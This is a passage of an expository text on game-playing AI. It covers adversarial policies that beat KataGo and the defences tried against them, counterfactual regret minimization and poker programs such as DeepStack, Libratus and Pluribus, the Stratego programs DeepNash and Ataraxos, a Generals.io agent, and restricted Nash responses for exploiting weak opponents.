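Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in samples of strategies from nine games, and others have found it in records of human play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed games from two chess websites. The layers were never much larger than 50 strategies, so a population of 50 was enough to keep training from going in circles. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Cycles were most common among strategies that won 40% to 60% of the time, and less common among stronger and weaker ones.

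Some games do not have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields, and every division loses to some other division. The Disc game, an artificial example, consists almost entirely of cycles.

These measurements can include only strategies that someone has played or trained, so the sample would not contain a strategy that beats strong players but that no competent player would normally use.

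### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such strategies in Go. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style training. They trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack.

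The adversary is a best response to one known opponent, KataGo, and its search includes an explicit model of that opponent. It uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent like itself. KataGo may search thousands of positions before it moves, but for speed the adversary usually predicts its moves without any search, and this approximation proved good enough.

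A new adversary loses every game against a program as strong as KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. They then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

The first successful adversary exploited the way finished games are scored. Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, territory does not count if enemy stones remain in it, even stones that human players would agree are dead. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

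Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger, although it could easily save the ring by capturing the adversary's stones inside it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

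Training the adversary for this cyclic attack, named for the ring of stones, took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used for KataGo's own training. The next table shows how the adversary did as KataGo searched more, measured in visits (simulations in KataGo's tree search).

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
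| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. More search helps, but it is an impractical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

These win rates also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and the value of the game is 0, then the 97.3% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95, where 1 would mean that KataGo lost every game.

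The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that strong play in Go is mostly free of cycles. The result is compatible with the spinning-top account, which predicts few cycles only near perfect play, because KataGo can be superhuman without being near perfect. But it undermines a practical conclusion one might draw from the account, that a program this strong no longer needs to train against varied opponents.

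People can use the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the player won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving the program a head start of nine extra stones. A professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have beaten several other top Go programs in the same way. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against, because its model kept predicting KataGo's moves.

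### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly:

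- **Practice positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on attack positions for up to 17 months.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A large ring might be hard for it to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

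They judged each defence by training new adversaries against the finished program.

| Defence | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation, as share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
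| Practice positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's computation rather than 14% because they estimate KataGo's training costs differently.)

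New adversaries beat all of the defences. Most still captured a ring of stones, with small variations in the ring's size or in the shape of the stones inside it. An amateur could handle any of these variations, but a program trained on some of them did not reliably recognise the others. The "gift" adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from recapturing.

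The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of its games when its opponent searched with 512 visits, but only 4% when its opponent used 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But the nine rounds made KataGo weaker in normal play, and the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

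The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. Even the original adversary, which had not trained against the new program, won 2.5% of its games against it. The result is weak evidence of how much computation an attack needs, because the new program had trained for only 563 processor-days, much less than its adversary.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program whose only opponent reasons the same way may learn a method of judging whether stones are safe that works in all its own games but fails on rings. If neither side ever attacks a ring, the program doesn't learn that rings can be in danger. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might find such attacks automatically and train the program to resist them, but they did not test this.

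Newer evidence that the weakness remains is anecdotal. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he described messy play that the program follows passively until it collapses, and said this can work even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. He did not demonstrate this in a controlled test, but his description matches Wang and colleagues' results.

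### Does average strength settle the matter?

A defender of self-play can reply that these attacks do not lower a program's average strength. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays good Go against it, and an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is not the better player overall.

A match in July 2026 supports the point about average strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He still lost the first game badly. He won the second by only 4.5 points, protecting his early lead with careful opening play rather than tricking the program.

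Average strength is a good guide to results against strangers who play normally, such as AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, but a poor one against opponents who can study a copy of the program and play it as often as they like. Once one person finds a weakness, others can exploit it too, as happened with the cyclic attack. An equilibrium strategy would be safe from such opponents, but self-play is sure to approach one only in idealised conditions. KataGo's results show that a program can remain far from equilibrium even when no human can match it in normal play.

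## Strategy under hidden information, from poker to Stratego

AlphaZero's search estimates the value of each position it reaches. This works in chess and Go because the board shows both players everything that matters. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means, which depends on how the bettor would have played other cards. Poker researchers developed different methods that compute a strategy for all possible hands together and aim directly at an equilibrium.

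### Why optimal play includes bluffing

A small poker game shows the problem. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player, the bettor, gets an ace or a queen with equal probability. The second, the caller, always gets a king, and both players know this. The bettor can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. After a bet, the caller can fold and lose the pot, or add a chip and compare cards.

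The bettor should always bet the ace, because betting it never earns less than checking. The harder decision is how often to bluff by betting the queen. The table shows the bettor's average profit per hand, in chips.

| How often the bettor bets the queen | If the caller always folds | If the caller always calls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One time in three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
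| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A caller can exploit a bettor who never bluffs by folding to every bet, and one who always bluffs by calling every bet. To find the best bluffing frequency, let b be the probability that the bettor bluffs with the queen. After a bet, the bettor holds the queen with probability b/(1 + b). Calling earns the caller (2b − 2)/(1 + b) on average, and folding earns −1. These are equal when b = 1/3, so the caller cannot exploit a bettor who bluffs at that rate.

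The caller's best strategy is to call two bets in three. Against that strategy, bluffing with the queen earns 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1 chip on average, the same as checking. Bluffing instead makes the ace more profitable, because the caller has to call often enough to discourage bluffs. Betting the ace earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.67 chips on average, compared with 1 chip against a caller who always folds.

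So the value of betting the ace depends on what the bettor does with the queen. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that a program therefore can't analyse a poker situation in isolation, as a chess program analyses a position. The right decision depends on which cards the opponent may hold. The opponent's actions give clues, but what they reveal depends on what the opponent has inferred about the player's cards.

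### Regret matching

Regret matching is a simple rule for learning to mix actions. After each round, the player calculates a regret for every action, which is what that action would have earned minus what the player actually earned. The player adds up these regrets over all rounds and chooses each action in proportion to its total:

probability of a = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(a′)

R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero if the total is negative. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

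Suppose a player throws rock and the opponent throws paper, so the player loses 1. Rock has a regret of 0. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the player throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

If the player throws scissors and the opponent throws rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The next mix is 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors.

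The average regret shrinks towards zero however the opponent plays. If both players of a two-player zero-sum game use the rule, neither could have gained much per round by playing a single action throughout. Each player's average strategy is therefore nearly a best response to the other's, so the two averages approach an equilibrium. The players' current strategies may keep swinging back and forth, as in fictitious play.

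### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker players make a sequence of decisions, each with different information. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended regret matching to such games with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information state. A program using CFR plays against itself and updates every copy after each iteration.

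Each copy needs a value for every action a at its information state I:

v(I, a) = Σ_h P(h) · u(h, a)

The sum covers all the histories h the player cannot tell apart at I. P(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to h if the player always chose the actions that lead there. u(h, a) is the average payoff if the player takes action a at h and both sides then follow their current strategies. The value is "counterfactual" because it assumes the player tried to reach I, even if the current strategy rarely reaches it. The regret for a is v(I, a) minus the average value of the player's current mix of actions at I.

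If both players start the ace-and-queen game by choosing each action half the time, betting the queen earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and checking it earns −1, so the mix earns −0.75. The bettor gets a queen half the time, so the regrets are 0.5 × 0.25 = +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking. In the second iteration, the bettor always bets the queen. But the caller has also learned to call every bet, so bluffing now loses 2 chips each time and the regret for checking rises.

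| Iteration | Queens the bettor bets | Bets the caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The caller eventually learns to fold more often, which makes bluffing worthwhile again. Over many iterations, the average strategies approach bluffing with one queen in three and calling two bets in three. CFR finds the right amount of bluffing without being told to bluff and without data on real opponents.

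### Solving poker, and solving it again during play

Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards and deals up to five shared cards in stages, with betting at each stage. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the forced bets that start a hand. In the two-player game, a program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

In 2015 Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta used CFR to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly. Their program, Cepheus, uses a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero so that an action comes back into use as soon as it starts to look good. The calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. A perfect adversary could win less than 1 mbb per hand against Cepheus, too little for a person to detect reliably in a lifetime of play.

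No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which makes the game far too large for this approach. Programs instead solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues report that this cut the number of situations from 10¹⁶⁰ to about 10¹⁴, but that each of four such programs lost more than 3,000 mbb in a test for weaknesses, four times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

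Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, doesn't store a strategy for the whole game. At each decision, it solves a small game that starts from the current situation, plays one action from the solution and discards the rest. For this to be safe, DeepStack has to keep track of two lists:

- Its own range, meaning the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand.
- A limit, for each hand the opponent might hold, on how much the opponent should be able to earn from here.

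If the new solution keeps the opponent within these limits, the opponent gains nothing by steering the game to this point, and re-solving does not make DeepStack more exploitable. DeepStack never estimates the opponent's hand from their bets, and how it updates the limits does not depend on which bet the opponent made.

DeepStack also avoids searching to the end of the hand. Beyond a certain depth, a neural network estimates the value of every hand either player could hold, given the shared cards, the pot and both players' ranges. A chess program's evaluation, by contrast, gives one number for a position. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network on millions of random poker situations that they had solved beforehand.

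They proved that if the network's error is below ε and each re-solve uses T iterations of CFR, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. To act within five seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the proof no longer applies to that faster version.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus (2017) started from a solution to a simplified version of poker, which they called a blueprint. In the later stages of a hand, it solved the rest of the game in finer detail, taking into account the opponent's exact bet. Each night of its match, Libratus also computed better replies to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that the blueprint did not cover. It used this data only to repair its own strategy, not to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

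The table includes Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's later program for six players.

| Program | Game | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player limit | Exact calculation | A perfect adversary wins under 1 mbb |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Two-player no-limit | About 44,900 hands against 33 professionals | Won 492 mbb |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days | Won 147 mbb |
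| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time | Won 48 mbb |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | Two professionals, 5,000 hands each, alone against five copies | Won 32 mbb |

DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was better than Libratus. Only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the required 3,000 hands, while Libratus faced specialists in two-player poker who had weeks to study it together. Later evidence also suggests that DeepStack had room to improve. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) report in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* that their own version of DeepStack lost to Slumbot, a strong benchmark program. Their improved program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by a very large margin.

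### Six players without a guarantee

Pluribus also combines a blueprint from self-play with further search during a hand. Its search has to allow for opponents who change their strategy later in the hand, so at the end of each line of play it examines, it lets every remaining player choose among four ways of continuing. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more often, call more often or raise more often. Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, which keeps its bets from revealing the hand it has.

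Pluribus had no minimax guarantee in six-player poker. As in the Lemonade Stand Game, several opponents can team up against one player, and an equilibrium strategy can lose if the others follow a different equilibrium. CFR may also fail to reach an equilibrium in such games. Brown and Sandholm therefore relied on match results to evaluate Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

Thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker played in the main test, according to Carnegie Mellon University. They knew which seat belonged to Pluribus and could study its play, while Pluribus used the same strategy throughout. Its win rate of 48 mbb had a standard error of 25, even after a correction that removes much of the luck of the cards. This is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but only a rough measure of its lead.

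In the other test, the five copies of Pluribus could not deliberately cooperate because the program does not know who else is at the table. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that Chris Ferguson, a six-time World Series of Poker winner, lost 25 mbb to the copies. Neither test measured how Pluribus would do against a table of people working together.

### One algorithm for chess and poker

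Student of Games, from Martin Schmid and colleagues at DeepMind, combines the poker methods with AlphaZero's. It grows a search tree selectively, as AlphaZero does, but uses CFR to compute the strategies in that tree. A neural network trained by self-play suggests actions and, like DeepStack's network, estimates the value of every possible hand. Nothing is hidden in chess, so each player has only one possible "hand" and the same procedure works.

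In the 2023 paper, Student of Games beat the poker program Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also won 55% of its games against the best program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player they can rarely see. It played chess and Go well but lost nearly all its Go games against AlphaZero. A single algorithm can therefore play games both with and without hidden information, though with some loss of strength.

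These methods work through every set of private information that a player could have. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but in Stratego the opponent's pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. A program can instead search without covering all the possibilities, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) showed with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares that their own pieces can reach.

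### DeepNash and the first strong Stratego player

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, on a 10 × 10 board. Players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the higher rank wins. Whoever captures the other's flag wins the game.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play. Its neural network maps what the player can see directly to a probability for each move, without searching or inferring the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces.

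Ordinary self-play could cycle through strategies here without settling on one, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the rewards to penalise a player for departing from a fixed reference strategy. With this penalty, learning settles on one strategy, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence of references leads to an equilibrium.

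DeepNash learned to bluff, much as CFR does in poker. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which it chased a colonel with a low-ranking scout. The human mistook the scout for the top-ranked marshal and lost a spy trying to trap it, because the spy is the only piece that can defeat a marshal by attacking it. In another game, DeepNash gave up two strong pieces to find out where the opponent's strongest ones were. It estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

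DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, which placed it among the site's top three players of all time. But this ranking overstated its strength compared with the best humans. By 2022 most players had left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

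### Ataraxos: damped self-play

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) make that criticism of DeepNash's results in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human at Stratego. Their paper appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe (2026) in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

Ataraxos also learns by self-play, with one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Its training limits how quickly the strategy can change and how far it can drift from a simple reference strategy, which for the move network is to choose a piece and then a move at random. In its simplest form, the update picks the new probabilities π that maximise

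Σ π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − β · KL(π, π_old)

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the reference strategy and π_old is the current one. KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Large values of α and β make the strategy change less.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains against a copy of itself and currently plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The best response is to play only paper, which would start the usual cycle. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and equal probabilities as the reference, the update instead gives rock 44%, paper 33% and scissors 23%. The player moves towards paper but still uses the other two, and repeated updates bring each probability to one third.

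Sokota and colleagues started with a strong pull towards the reference and large updates, then reduced both during training. The initial settings allowed quick progress without cycling, and the weaker pull later let the strategy become more refined. When they reduced the pull too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but then its play lost variety, and it stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

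### The belief network and the one-step search

Sokota and colleagues first trained their program through self-play, then trained a belief network on games between copies of it. The network predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player can see. The researchers can see both sides in these games, so they have the correct answers to train it on.

During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move in three steps:

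1. **Guess.** The belief network produces a sample of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. **Play out.** For each candidate move, the move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves from those arrangements and then estimates who will win. The average is the value of the candidate.
3. **Update.** Ataraxos applies one more training-style update to its probabilities for this decision alone, and draws its move from the result.

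The search remains practical with 10³³ possible arrangements because it does not have to work out a complete strategy for each one, as DeepStack does for every hand. It takes about 1.3 seconds a move on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The search can only make one update's worth of improvement, which limits its strength.

The belief network has learned to predict what the opponent's hidden pieces would probably be if Ataraxos had made the opponent's moves. It has learned nothing about individual opponents, so if a human always puts the flag in the same corner, the network doesn't retain this from one game to the next. During a game, it treats the human's moves as if another copy of Ataraxos had made them. This suits a program that aims for an equilibrium, but it means Ataraxos doesn't exploit the human's habits.

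Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search adds, using Elo ratings.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume a randomly playing opponent | 2,148 |
| Search without the limit on departing from the move network | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 points, enough to win about two games in three against the move network alone. Replacing the trained belief network with crude guesses removes about 70 of those points, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap slightly.

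The last row shows that relying too heavily on a model of the opponent can weaken a program. Without the limit, the search chose whatever did best against the move network's own play. It exploited quirks that other opponents do not share, and played much worse than the network did without any search.

### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. No human had achieved that margin at the highest level. Chance plays a large part in Stratego because good players have to randomise, so even champions regularly lose games to weaker players.

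The conditions favoured Niemeijer in one respect. The series lasted three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. If he had found a weakness, he could have exploited it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program.

Niemeijer had still more time to learn in a second contest, at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against Ataraxos's networks without search and lost 21–26, with 3 draws. He then lost 14–31, with 5 draws, to the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way as the version he had just studied.

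These results are much better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's games against unsuspecting opponents. They still do not establish an upper bound on Ataraxos's exploitability, because a trained adversary might find a weakness that strong human players have missed, as happened with KataGo.

Ataraxos also cost far less to train than DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues trained its networks on 16 H100 processors for a week and on 4 more for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. They estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games and DeepNash from 5.5 billion, so cheaper hardware and faster software explain only part of the difference.

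The same design set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Researchers had long assumed that methods built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose learning in games with hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. The main general-purpose alternative, the policy gradient, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely otherwise. Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested how well this method could perform on its own in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

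In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base, called the general. They see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. Both players move every half second.

Straka and colleagues always trained their agent against its current self. They used no league of past opponents like AlphaStar's, no human games, and no reward except for winning or losing. They made early training easier by placing the two generals close together, and added a small bonus for unpredictable play to keep the agent from settling on a narrow strategy too soon. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

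They then entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. By 20 September 2026 it had beaten the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent could not make more moves than a person, but it always had enough time to choose its moves, which may explain part of its lead in such a fast game.

The version that played on the ladder used a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stages of training, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights. Straka and colleagues suspect that it preserves ways of handling opponents that the agent no longer meets in self-play. If so, averaging provides a little of the benefit of training with a population of agents, with almost no extra computation.

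The agent has no separate belief network, but it seems to have learned to estimate where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and examined how one part of the network distributes its attention over them. After the two armies had met but before the general was visible, this attention peaked on the correct patch 32% of the time and within one patch of it 79% of the time. Random guesses would have scored 1.6% and 12%. This suggests that the agent implicitly models the hidden part of the game, though Straka and colleagues did not establish that it uses this model to choose its moves.

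## Exploiting a weak opponent without becoming exploitable

Poker programs such as DeepStack and Libratus do not try to exploit weak players, which is a drawback when total winnings matter. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes an event at the annual computer poker competition that went to the program that won the most money overall. Two years in a row, the winner lost to some opponents but took enough from the weakest to come first.

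A player can choose a strategy between an equilibrium and a best response to a model of the opponent, winning part of the available money with less risk than the best response carries. Some of these compromises offer a much better trade-off between winnings and risk than others.

### What a limited risk can buy

In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling proposed first setting a limit, ε, on how exploitable the program's strategy may be. Strategies within this limit are called ε-safe, and the program plays the one that earns the most against its model of the opponent. They also gave an algorithm that adjusts ε during play, and proved that in the long run it earns at least what an unexploitable strategy guarantees, even against an opponent that the program cannot model.

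The rock-heavy player from the earlier examples (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors) shows what a given ε can buy. Paper earns 0.25 a round against this player, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so a strategy earns

0.25 × (probability of paper − probability of scissors)

A different opponent could punish the strategy in two ways. Always throwing scissors wins, on average, the program's probability of paper minus its probability of rock, and always throwing paper wins its probability of rock minus its probability of scissors. If both amounts must stay within ε, paper can be at most 2ε more likely than scissors. The program earns 0.25 times that difference, so it can earn at most 0.25 × 2ε = ε/2. It reaches this limit by playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 1/3 + ε and scissors with probability 1/3 − ε.

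At ε = 1/3, the program no longer plays scissors. It plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3, and wins an average of 1/6 a round. To win more, it has to replace rock with paper. Moving a probability of 0.01 from rock to paper adds 0.0025 to its average winnings but lets an opponent who always plays scissors win another 0.02. Each unit of extra risk now adds only 1/8 of a unit of winnings, compared with 1/2 when the program was replacing scissors with paper.

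A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each round to choose between the equilibrium strategy and the best response. If the program plays pure paper in a third of the rounds and the uniform strategy in the rest, its exploitability is also 1/3, but it earns only 1/3 × 0.25 = 1/12.

| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Earns against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
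| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Best strategy at the same risk | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Best response | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The coin toss does worse because it still throws scissors in two rounds out of nine, and scissors loses to this player's favourite throw.

### The restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation even in moderately large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to find the same strategies by solving an ordinary game. They imagine a program that has played an old version of its opponent. The new version is likely to play, say, 75% of hands the same way, so the program should exploit those hands while being ready for any play in the other 25%.

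The modified game expresses this as follows:

1. **Draw.** Before each hand, a random draw decides what the opponent may do. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise it can play as it likes.
2. **Play.** The program does not see the result of the draw, so it has to use one strategy for both cases.
3. **Solve.** An equilibrium-finding method such as CFR solves this game. The program's side of the equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

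If t is the model, the program is choosing s to maximise

p · u(s, t) + (1 − p) · minₜ′ u(s, t′)

When p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and when p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

In rock-paper-scissors the value of the game is 0, so the formula becomes p × winnings − (1 − p) × exploitability. Moving a probability of x from scissors to paper adds x/2 to the winnings and x to the exploitability, so it is worthwhile if p · x/2 > (1 − p) · x, or p > 2/3. Moving x from rock to paper adds x/4 to the winnings and 2x to the exploitability, so it is worthwhile if p · x/4 > (1 − p) · 2x, or p > 8/9.

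| p | Restricted Nash response | Winnings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

At p = 0.75, for example, the free opponent in equilibrium throws scissors 58% of the time, paper 42% and never rock. Combined with the model's throws, this makes rock and paper equally good for the program, which is why it mixes them.

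Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. Suppose one could. It would do better when the opponent has to follow the model and no worse when the opponent is free, so it would score higher in the modified game. That is impossible because the restricted Nash response already has the highest score in that game.

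The choice of p also limits the risk. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, give the bound

exploitability ≤ gain × p / (1 − p)

where the gain is what the strategy earns against the model above the value of the game. The bound holds because the program could always play an equilibrium strategy, so p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability cannot be negative. At p = 2/3 in the example, it gives 1/6 × 2 = 1/3, which is exact. At higher values of p it can be far too pessimistic.

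Assuming that the free opponent plays a perfect counter-strategy may be too pessimistic. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) argue in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a program with a fairly good model should prepare for opponents close to the model. They prove that a small enough error in the model can reduce the program's payoff by only a small amount. If the rock-heavy player's true probabilities each differ from the model by at most 0.05, always playing paper still earns at least 0.15 a round.

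### Results in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested how much model errors matter in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, usually for five million hands each, and counted each program's actions in every situation of a simplified version of the game. From these counts they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each program. They chose p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game.

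The next table gives the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages cover matches against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy.

| Target | Near-equilibrium strategy against target | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
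| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
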